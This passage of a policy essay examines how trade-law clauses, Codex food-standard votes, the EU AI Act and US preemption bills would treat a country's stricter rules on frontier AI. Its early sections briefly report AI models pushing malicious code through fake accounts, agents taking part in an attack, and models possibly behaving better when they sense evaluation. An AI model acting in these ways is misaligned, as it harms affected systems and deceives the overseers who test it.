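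D would have a much better case against models whose weights anyone can download. Users who run a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's classifiers. The tests therefore better match conditions after release, and requiring classifiers would protect people less. For the other models, D would need to know how often users get around the safeguards. The hormone ruling would help here, because it allowed regulators to consider how people misuse a product in practice.

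### Would expert disagreement help?

A country can meet the food safety test if a respected minority of scientists supports its position. AI experts do disagree with each other, but often not about what D needs to show.

The UK institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They differ over why newer models behaved better. The models may have been better trained, or they may have realised more often that they were being evaluated. The second explanation would help D, because good test results would then be weak evidence of how a model behaves after release. If the first is true, D's evidence is about a problem that developers have begun to fix. A panel could accept both explanations as respectable and still find that neither is an assessment of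 the risk from the models D has banned.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment would be useful to both countries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment (the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) that the company has not noticed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low.

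C would emphasise that even a critic with access to unpublished material thought the risk was low. D would emphasise that Jurkovic and colleagues reached that view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. On that reasoning, people have less cause for confidence as models become more capable. This is a fairly good argument for a ban that begins at a stated level of capability, but it doesn't establish where D should put the threshold. The review also concerned catastrophes, and D might want to prevent ordinary break-ins, which are less serious but have already happened.

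A second set of reviews covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its claim that this risk was "very low". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. D could use these reviews to argue that a developer's assurances need outside checking. The reviews would support a rule requiring independent review much better than a ban on models that can hack.

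### A provisional ban

D would probably do better with a provisional ban, because it could then use the weakness of the evidence in its case. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent". Writing in a personal capacity, she says researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report benchmark results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. In 2025, the first International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma": they may have to act before the evidence is clear, or wait and be unprepared.

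The incidents of 2026 would then count as the information available so far. D would have to prove only that scientists cannot yet properly assess the danger of released models and that the ban reasonably reflects what they do know, not that the models are dangerous. D would also have to keep looking for better evidence and review the ban.

It would be difficult to decide how often to hold the reviews. The UK institute first reported the Claude Mythos 5 incident on 4 August and published its detailed investigation, alongside Anthropic's, on 23 October, 80 days later. A three-month limit like the one in the health regulations would allow time for about one such investigation. Developers might release new models in the meantime, and D would have to decide whether evidence about the old ones still applied. But if reviews took place only every few years, C could reasonably say that the ban was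 effectively permanent.

A ban also removes one source of evidence, since people in D cannot lawfully use the models, so D would have to learn from other countries. A year of use in C without serious harm would be strong evidence against a ban meant to prevent frequent, moderate damage. It would be weaker evidence against a ban meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, because most people would expect a year without one even if the risk were too high.

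### Evidence that developers hold

D may be unable to get the evidence it needs, even if it is willing to look. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their reasoning, but OpenAI chose the questions and dates they could examine. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff member took part, the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes, to analyse the records.

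METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this, but D has such powers only over companies within its jurisdiction.

To find the causes of an incident, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can do these things.

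Access is improving. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). D could use METR's findings, just as the food safety rules allow a country to use another body's risk assessment.

But D might not be able to show a panel the evidence behind the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a panel would have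 good reason to want to see it.

WTO panels may draw conclusions against a government that refuses to hand over information. That would help D if C's government had the evidence, but C could truthfully reply that the developer had it. An AI treaty could fix this by requiring a country that challenges a safety rule to obtain the relevant records from its developers and show them to the panel in confidence. If the country didn't produce them, the panel could presume that they would have supported the stricter country. This presumption would be unfair if D had asked for trade secrets it didn't need, so the panel would have to decide which records were relevant.

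### Who should have to prove what

D's ban would fare very differently depending on which clause the negotiators chose. The table covers only complaints brought under the treaty that contains that clause.

| Clause | What D has to provide | Likely result on the evidence of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules allowed, as in the Montreal Protocol | Nothing, if its rule is clearly stricter | The ban stands |
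| Reasons and notice, as in the health regulations | Available information, notice to an international body and regular reviews | Good chance for downloadable models, but less for others, because D could require safeguards |
| Risk assessment, as for food | Evidence about the released models | Probably fails for models with safeguards, uncertain for downloadable ones |
| Uniform rule | No evidence would be enough | The ban fails |

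As with food, a duty to give reasons makes it harder to disguise protectionism as safety. Suppose D has a developer of its own whose models are just below the ban's threshold. If D has to publish its reasoning, other countries can ask why it set the threshold there. The duty is especially useful in AI because few countries have frontier developers. In the rest, almost any strict rule on frontier models will mainly affect foreign companies, so that effect is little evidence of a government's motives.

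If D had written its assessment, it would also have seen that its evidence supported a ban on downloadable models much better than a ban on all models.

One objection to making countries justify stricter rules is that the burden falls on the country that wants to be careful, and a small country may be unable to meet it, as with food. If nobody knows whether a class of models is safe, a country that must meet a strict test of scientific proof cannot keep those models out. This is a serious objection to a test like the one for food, but a much weaker one to a duty to give notice and explain a decision using the information available, which a competent regulator could do in a few weeks.

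A fair test would also require evidence for the standard itself. The Codex limits for hormones relied on published assessments by an expert committee, so the EU could read them and say where it disagreed. An international AI standard might have no comparable assessment and simply reflect what developers already do or what governments could agree on. It would then make little sense to ask D for scientific proof that the agreed tests are inadequate, since nobody would have had to justify those tests in the first place. Negotiators could require countries to justify stricter rules only after the standards body has published its own evidence and its assumptions about safeguards.

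## Whether common standards raise or lower national rules in practice

There is little evidence that countries with strict food rules have lowered them to match an international standard, even when trade law backs the standard. Countries with few rules of their own have often raised their standards by copying Codex. The legal force of Codex standards has most visibly affected the negotiations over them. Some governments that ban a substance have tried to stop Codex from adopting a limit for it, or to attach a footnote that would remove the limit's legal effect.

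An AI standard could likewise lead countries with weak rules to raise them and countries with strict rules to lower them. Governments may also set the standard itself higher or lower because of the legal effect it will have. This is easy to miss because it happens before there is a standard to compare national rules with.

### What a compromise costs under a floor and under a ceiling

Negotiators might propose a compromise at 4 to the four countries that would choose 2, 4, 6 and 9 without a standard. The table shows how far each country would have to move from its preferred level.

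| | Preferred level | Floor at 4 | Ceiling at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | Up 2 | No change |
| Country B | 4 | No change | No change |
| Country C | 6 | No change | Down 2 |
| Country D | 9 | No change | Down 5 |

If the standard is a floor, D can accept 4 and keep its stricter rules at home, and it may gain because A has to raise its rules. If the standard is a ceiling, accepting 4 would force D to lower its rules by 5 points, so D will resist it. A would object to the floor but favor the ceiling, which would let its exporters sell in C and D without meeting stricter rules.

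The least willing country is therefore A for a floor and D for a ceiling. If the body decides by consensus, A can hold a floor down to 2 or 3. D can refuse any ceiling below 9, and a ceiling of 9 would bind nobody. Majority voting removes both vetoes, so D could be bound by a ceiling it voted against.

D loses less under a conditional ceiling. If D thinks it has a 60% chance of justifying its rule, it expects to lose 2 points (40% of 5), plus the cost of the evidence.

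### The growth hormone votes of 1991 and 1995

Codex offers a rough test, because its standards gained legal force in 1995 while its voting rules stayed the same. Victor explains in *Risk Management and the World Trading System* that before 1995 a country could ignore a standard it disliked. A strict country therefore lost nothing by voting for a lenient standard.

In 1991, the Commission voted on limits for four growth hormones. Finland, Norway and Sweden did not let their own farmers use hormones for growth, but they accepted the experts' safety assessment and voted for the limits, according to the report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991). The members of the European Economic Community, which also banned the practice, voted against. The Commission rejected the limits by 27 votes to 12.

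In 1995, with the SPS Agreement in force, the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for five hormones. The EU proposed postponing the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28, according to the Commission's report of that meeting. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which had voted for the limits in 1991, now supported delay. Eight of the nine countries that had abstained in 1991, including Mexico and Thailand, now opposed delay. The Commission then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29 in a secret ballot.

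These changes fit the bargaining example well, since both sides had more at stake once a limit could help decide a trade dispute. Norway and Switzerland are better evidence than Finland and Sweden, which had joined the EU in January 1995 and may have followed its position. A vote for delay is also not quite a vote against the limits, and the final ballot was secret, so it isn't known how each country voted.

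The Community's opposition in 1991 fits less well, because it could have ignored the limits. It may have expected the new trade treaties to make them harder to ignore. Some delegates pointed out at the time that the treaties' negotiators already recognised Codex as the main technical body for food.

### Ractopamine and zilpaterol

The closest vote came in July 2012, on limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow faster. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes three ballots. Members agreed 92 to 41 to vote in secret, 68 to 64 to vote on adoption at all, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. FAO (2012) also counted seven abstentions. In a statement reprinted in pig333's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the European Commission complained of a single-vote difference. The margin was two votes, although one country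 changing sides would have produced a tie.

The EU had asked for the secret ballot, although when the United States asked for one in 1995, the European Community's observer called it regrettable.

| Year | Limits for | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Four growth hormones | 12 | 27 | 9 | Rejected |
| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | Adopted |
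| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | Adopted |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol, another growth promoter | 88 | 49 | 11 | Adopted |

The number of countries taking part rose from 48 to 148. Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, found a similar rise in attendance at the Commission's meetings, from an average of 56 countries before 1995 to 121 afterwards. These averages are preliminary and don't separate the effect of trade law from the growth in Codex membership. In several committees, attendance began rising during the trade negotiations, before the SPS Agreement took effect.

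Votes like these are rare. The 2012 meeting also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits, but the American delegates reported a vote only on ractopamine.

An expert committee had already assessed what residue was safe, so the governments could adopt the proposed limits, reject them or wait, but were not bargaining over a number as the four countries do. Legal force seems to have affected whether Codex had a standard more than how strict the standard was. In 1995, for example, the Commission voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. It had still not adopted them 20 years later, even after a third expert assessment, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). Delay helps a country with a ban because its opponents have no Codex limit to cite, though the country still needs a risk assessment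 under the SPS Agreement.

### How the losing countries responded

The EU kept its bans after both defeats. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding and that the Community's ban on growth hormones had applied since 1988, according to Hansard (1995). The EU then spent years defending that ban at the WTO. In October 2012 EU ministers said they regretted the ractopamine vote and kept the ban on ractopamine, according to the conclusions reprinted by 3tres3 (2012).

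The EU and its allies tried to change how Codex makes standards. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) contains draft ministers' conclusions, which noted that Codex texts had gained legal relevance through the WTO and suggested stopping work early on drafts that had no prospect of consensus. Some governments also wanted any vote to require a large majority. At the July meeting, the EU had opposed asking the experts to assess zilpaterol because it intended to block consensus on any limit they proposed.

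The experts assessed zilpaterol anyway. The Commission voted at one session to advance limits for the drug and considered final adoption at the next, in 2023. Leprêtre (2024) describes a last-minute British proposal, supported by China, to add a footnote saying that countries should trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement. In effect, Britain was willing to accept the standard if it was not a ceiling. Some members feared the footnote would create second-class standards, and others thought it unnecessary because Codex standards are voluntary. The Commission adopted the limits without it. China called the result a failure of Codex, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023), and the EU said it would still refuse the meat.

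The EU has used a similar device for food additives. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?* describes how the EU accepted some additives only with a footnote making their use subject to national legislation, which frustrated other Codex members. These footnotes are probably the best evidence for the bargaining effect, because they separate the content of a standard, which the governments that proposed them could accept, from its legal force.

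Concern about legal force extends beyond Europe. At another meeting after the WTO agreements, members adopted a broad set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16. The United States objected that governments had not had time to consider the legal impact, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report.

### Countries that copied the standard

Victor looked for the "harmonizing down" that critics of the SPS Agreement had predicted and did not find it in the agreement's first years. He concluded that international standards had remarkably little effect on national rules, except in developing countries that had few rules to begin with. In those countries, the standards filled gaps and raised protection.

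There was a similar difference before the WTO. By 1993, countries had formally accepted Codex commodity standards in only 12% of the possible cases. When developing countries accepted a standard, they accepted it in full 56% of the time, compared with 18% for rich countries. Rich countries often accepted a standard with deviations that let them keep their existing rules.

*Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?* traced Codex standards on additives and supplements through national laws and found that their influence was "neither automatic nor uniform". Nicaragua, for instance, made additives legal if Codex had accepted them. In the zilpaterol debate, some developing countries that don't allow the drug still wanted a Codex limit so they could check imported meat against it. A voluntary standard can work as a floor for a country that has no laboratory able to set its own limit.

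Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, disagrees with Victor and argues that Codex standards "strip national regulators of their discretion", although they are not binding. They disagree partly because Pereira looks at what the law lets regulators do, while Victor looked at what they had done so far. If governments quietly dropped strict proposals, that would support Pereira's view, but, as with trade complaints, the published record would not show it.

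### National residue limits compared with Codex

Pesticide residue limits are easier to compare than most rules because they are all numbers on the same scale. Codex has no limit for many combinations of pesticide and food, so it provides neither a floor nor a ceiling for them. Before the WTO existed, GAO's *International Food Safety*, a study by the US Congress's auditors, counted over 3,300 Codex limits for particular pesticides on particular foods, compared with 8,500 in the United States.

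*Retreat from Harmonization* (2017) reports that national pesticide limits moved away from Codex after 1995, which suggests that the SPS Agreement did not lead strict countries to weaken their limits. In the 1990s, most countries in practice used the Codex limit or, if there was none, accepted the exporter's. Many have since set their own. A 2026 review, *Pesticide Residues in Fruits*, still finds substantial differences between EU, US and Codex limits.

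The International Coffee Organization's *Comparison between Codex Alimentarius and selected national standards* includes a table of pesticide limits for coffee that gives an idea of the pattern. These are the limits for the first seven pesticides in its alphabetical list, in milligrams per kilogram. A lower number is stricter, and a dash means the table gives no limit.

| Pesticide | Codex | EU | Japan | Brazil |
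|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldicarb | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Azoxystrobin | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Benzovindiflupyr | 0.15 | – | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Boscalid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Buprofezin | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | – |
| Carbendazim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Carbofuran | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Of the 18 national limits, 11 match Codex, 4 are stricter and 3 are looser. Seven pesticides on one crop are too few to estimate a worldwide share, but they show that countries depart from Codex in both directions. The United States, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya are also stricter than Codex on carbofuran, for which the Codex limit dates from 1999, so strictness is not confined to rich importers. Codex is sometimes stricter. *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 56th Session* compares a proposed Codex limit of 0.9 for a fungicide on cumin seed with an EU limit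 of 1.5.

Larger studies combine many such gaps into one score. CARD's *The Protectionism of Food Safety Standards in International Agricultural Trade* describes an index based on the percentage by which each national limit departs from the Codex limit. The EU's buprofezin limit, for example, is 87.5% below the Codex one. The index is useful for comparing countries, but calling the result "protectionism" assumes that the Codex limits are the right ones. Many national limits are also defaults for pesticides that the country has not specifically regulated, so a strict limit may not reflect a decision about that pesticide.

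National limits for veterinary drugs stay closer to Codex limits. Where a Codex limit exists, national limits are seldom much stricter, although Codex covers only a small share of drug and food combinations. Codex standards have often followed existing practice in rich countries, so close agreement does not prove that countries copied them. Comparing residue limits can also miss bans, such as the EU's ban on growth promoters.

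### When a strict market pulls others up

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described one way trade can raise standards. A company that wants to sell in a rich, strict market redesigns its product. Once it has paid for the change, it has a reason to support the same rule at home, because the rule will burden rivals that have not adapted. Vogel's best-known example is car emissions. The United States let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's.

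The legal scholar Anu Bradford showed in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies may follow a strict rule worldwide even if no other government adopts it. This requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a government that wants strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Making one version of the product for all markets must also be cheaper than making several.

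Beef does not meet the last condition. A rancher can raise some cattle without hormones for Europe and treat the rest, so the EU's ban did not end hormone use in America. The draft conclusions of 2012 asked the European Commission to ensure that countries allowing ractopamine kept a separate production chain for meat sold to the EU.

Frontier AI meets this condition only in part. Developers are unlikely to train a separate model for each market, so a strict rule on training, or on tests before the first release, could affect users everywhere. But they can easily vary filters and monitoring by country. A developer that serves users from its own computers can also choose not to serve a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable.

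Having few developers helps a large market, because its regulator can watch all of them closely, but weakens a small one, which may lose much of the available technology if two or three companies stay away. It could also strengthen Vogel's mechanism, since big developers can afford tests that smaller rivals can't. Standards can affect food exporters unevenly too. *Trade Barriers or Safety Standards?*, a study of fruit trade between 40 importers and 42 exporters from 1996 to 2023, associates each additional pesticide limit with a 0.61% fall in exports from lower-middle-income countries and a 0.71% rise in exports from richer ones.

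A ceiling would interfere with this upward pull, which depends on the strict market being free to stay strict. Suppose D's market is so important that C's developers build to D's standard of 9, and C then adopts 9 too. The four countries end at 2, 4, 9 and 9, with an average of 6. A floor of 5 would raise the average to 7. A ceiling of 5 would reduce it to 4, since C would no longer have a stricter country to follow.

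### When competition pulls rules down

Governments may also relax their rules to keep or attract companies. This works best when strict rules are expensive, companies can move easily, and they can keep serving the same customers after they leave. Ship registration meets all three conditions, but food residue limits do not. A country can apply the same limits to imports, so its farmers gain nothing by moving abroad. Arguments about competitiveness can also be effective when companies are unlikely to leave, as the accusation of gold-plating in American banking shows.

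In AI, whether a developer can avoid a country's rules by moving depends largely on what those rules cover. Moving to A doesn't help if D regulates every model offered to its residents. But if D regulates only training within its borders, the developer can train the model in A and still sell it in D over the internet. Moving would not be easy, since frontier training needs large data centres, a lot of power and scarce staff, but a developer could build its next data centre elsewhere. Fast progress adds to the pressure to move, because a three-month delay may cost a developer more than the tests themselves.

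A floor is most valuable in these conditions. If competition would otherwise drive all four countries down to 2, a floor of 5 that they all enforced would keep them at 5.

### What the least willing will accept

An AI standard would need the support of the countries where the leading developers are, whatever the formal voting rule. Codex members could outvote the EU on ractopamine and still have a limit that other countries could use. But if the United States and China rejected a standard for frontier models, it would not cover most of the companies it was meant for. The two governments therefore have something close to a veto over a floor. Countries with strict rules and large markets would have a weaker veto over a ceiling, since they could refuse to join a treaty that gave it legal force.

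Codex's expert committee limits this kind of bargaining by proposing a number that governments can accept or reject. AI has no accepted method for turning test results into a safe level of capability, so governments would probably have to bargain over the threshold. Agreement is harder when a proposal leaves the threshold's legal effect vague. D might accept a threshold of 4 as a floor, but if D suspects that a trade panel could later treat the threshold as a ceiling, D has to negotiate as though it were a ceiling.

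The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters more when standards go out of date quickly. If a floor for AI testing is out of date after two years, strict countries can add new tests while they wait for the next version. Under a ceiling, they would have to justify each addition against a standard that everyone may know is old. A WTO member would be in a similar position if an exporter challenged its carbofuran rule by citing a Codex limit from 1999.

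## How EU and US AI law decide whether stricter local rules survive

The EU and the United States both face the choice of whether to let their states set stricter AI rules than the common one, and an international standard would raise the same choice for countries. The EU made the AI Act close to a uniform rule, so member states can add very little on the matters it covers. Congress has not passed a common rule. Proposals before it range from a three-year ban on state laws about AI development to an outline that would reportedly leave stronger state laws in force.

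### What an EU member state may add

Recital 1 of the AI Act describes the act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the act explicitly authorises the restrictions. Recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves, but EU judges use them to decide how much freedom the law leaves member states. The act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are detailed enough that judges would probably treat them as complete, leaving member states no room to add stricter ones.

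It is less clear what a country may do about systems on which the act places few or no requirements. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the law could block national rules for such systems and put nothing in their place. Italy avoided the question in its 2025 AI law. After the European Commission commented on the draft, the final version included a clause stating that the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

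The act does contain some savings clauses. Under Article 2(11), a member state may keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on how employers use AI. The state does not have to justify these laws, as is also the case under the labour clause in the ILO constitution.

| National measure | Allowed? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger rights for workers whose employers use AI | Yes | Article 2(11) |
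| Rules on AI used only for defence or national security | Yes, because the act does not apply | Article 2(3) |
| Tighter limits on the use of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places | Yes | Articles 5(5) and 26(10) |
| Action against a particular high-risk system that complies with the act but is still dangerous | Yes, but the European Commission reviews it | Article 82 |
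| An extra test for all high-risk systems | Only through Article 114 of the EU treaty | Recital 1 |
| A national test before the release of frontier models | Almost certainly not | Recital 1 and Article 88 |

The last row matters most for frontier safety. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce these duties. If Country D were a member state and wanted its own laboratory to test each model before release, it would have to persuade the Commission to demand more from developers or the other members to change the law.

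### The narrow route in Article 114

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the main legal basis for the AI Act and many other single-market laws. It lets a member state ask the European Commission for permission to keep or introduce a stricter rule, and the conditions depend on whether that rule is older than the EU law.

Under Article 114(4), a country can seek to keep a stricter rule that predates the EU law for reasons such as public security, human health and the environment. Denmark did so for its lower limits on nitrites in meat, but the Commission refused. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice annulled that refusal, ruling that Denmark could rely on its own assessment of the risk, even without new evidence. Few countries can use Article 114(4) for AI, since hardly any had AI safety laws before 2024.

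For a newer rule, Article 114(5) requires all of the following:

1. new scientific evidence;
2. a purpose connected with the environment or the working environment;
3. a problem specific to that member state;
4. a problem that arose after the EU adopted the common law.

If the Commission does not decide within six months, the rule counts as approved. The Commission must also check that the rule is not a disguised restriction on trade. In 2003, it refused to let the Austrian province of Upper Austria ban genetically modified crops because it saw neither new evidence nor a problem specific to the province. The Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007.

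This test is harder to meet than the SPS Agreement's test for food. The EU's hormone ban needed a risk assessment, but the EU did not have to prove that hormones were more dangerous to Europeans than to Americans. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon would endanger every member state in much the same way, so Country D could fail the test even with excellent evidence of the danger.

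The requirement makes sense if a problem shared by all members should have a common solution, but it works less well when that solution takes a long time.

### How a standard becomes part of the AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of a law. They acquire legal effect in four steps:

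1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for particular requirements.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies drafts them, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against its request and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Under Article 40, a system or model that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

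The standards remain voluntary for companies. A developer may use another method, but then has to show without the presumption that its system complies.

National regulators have less choice. Germany required extra approval for certain building products, including pipe seals and insulation, that already met harmonised standards, because it considered the standards incomplete. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law and should have used the official procedure for objecting to a standard. The case concerned an older law on construction products, but the Court would probably rule the same way against a member state that demanded more than a harmonised AI standard. That state could object to the standard, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw the presumption of conformity for everyone.

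If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate work, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself. It may do so only if no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected within a reasonable time. Following the specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. Common specifications put more pressure on companies than harmonised standards do, because a company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They give the Commission some protection against a standards committee that delays or weakens a text.

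### Would the EU accept an ISO/IEC standard as sufficient?

An international standard can enter EU law through the second step. CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt an international standard as a European one, with changes where necessary. They have adopted ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. But an adopted standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it for that purpose.

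ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, shows why the Commission might not do so. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people but lets it decide how much of that risk to accept. A company might reasonably judge that wrongly rejecting a few job applicants hardly threatens its objectives. CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate quality management standard for the act and put it out for public comment in October 2025.

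Another obstacle is that ISO and IEC sell their standards. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the public had an overriding interest in free access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Later that year, ISO and IEC sued the Commission over free access to texts based on their work.

The International Chamber of Commerce wants European and international standards to match, but a shared definition of risk would require deciding whose risk to measure. If the EU accepted an ISO/IEC text unchanged, that text would be a ceiling for 27 countries on the points it covered, even though its drafters wrote it as a voluntary guide.

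The standards missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The EU also postponed the requirements that the standards support. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

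The postponement shows the main weakness of a uniform rule. Companies have a good reason to want the standards before the obligations take effect. But a member state that thinks 16 months is too long probably cannot apply its own version of the requirements in the meantime. Buzbee's worry about one institution deciding for everyone applies to timetables as well as to levels of protection.

### Floor and ceiling preemption in the United States

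Floor preemption would leave stricter state AI laws in force, while ceiling preemption would displace them. Ceiling preemption produces a uniform rule if Congress also imposes duties on developers nationwide. Otherwise, it removes state laws without replacing them. A moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws without imposing federal duties, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

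The state laws most directly at stake are in California, New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's came first. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

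- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to meet any particular level of safety. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, whose framework complies with the law even though it describes the company's practices only briefly and in general terms.

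California has also imposed its own ceiling through SB 53, which overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would copy much of SB 53 into federal law and add audits by licensed independent organisations. In exchange, Section 121 would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, general laws, court-made remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive, and the preemption would expire after three years.

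Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the floor of state law into a federal ceiling. The sponsors said the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between the two.

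The bigger problem was the draft's broad definition of "development", which included setting training objectives, training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock thinks judges would consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding requirements for slaughterhouses, so California had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule on selling chatbots if a developer could comply only by retraining its model.

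Bullock expected the June draft to preempt both a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. He was unsure whether it would preempt several state laws on chatbots and children. He called the federal safety provisions the best yet proposed, but concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

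The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrowed its limits on state law. The bill, introduced in July, bars states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Section 9 leaves states free to regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change resolved the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which now supports the bill.

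The meaning of "new" is still unclear. It could cover any duty that federal law does not already impose, in which case California could keep a duty identical to the federal one. It could instead cover only duties adopted after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would survive entirely. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as displaced, so the sponsors evidently intend neither the second reading nor a general exemption for existing laws. A court would start with the bill's text, though, and might give the summary little weight.

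The section on incident reporting is also broader than its title suggests. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size, although the federal definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers frontier models. The responsible federal official could raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, both the states and the federal government might be unable to require incident reports about them.

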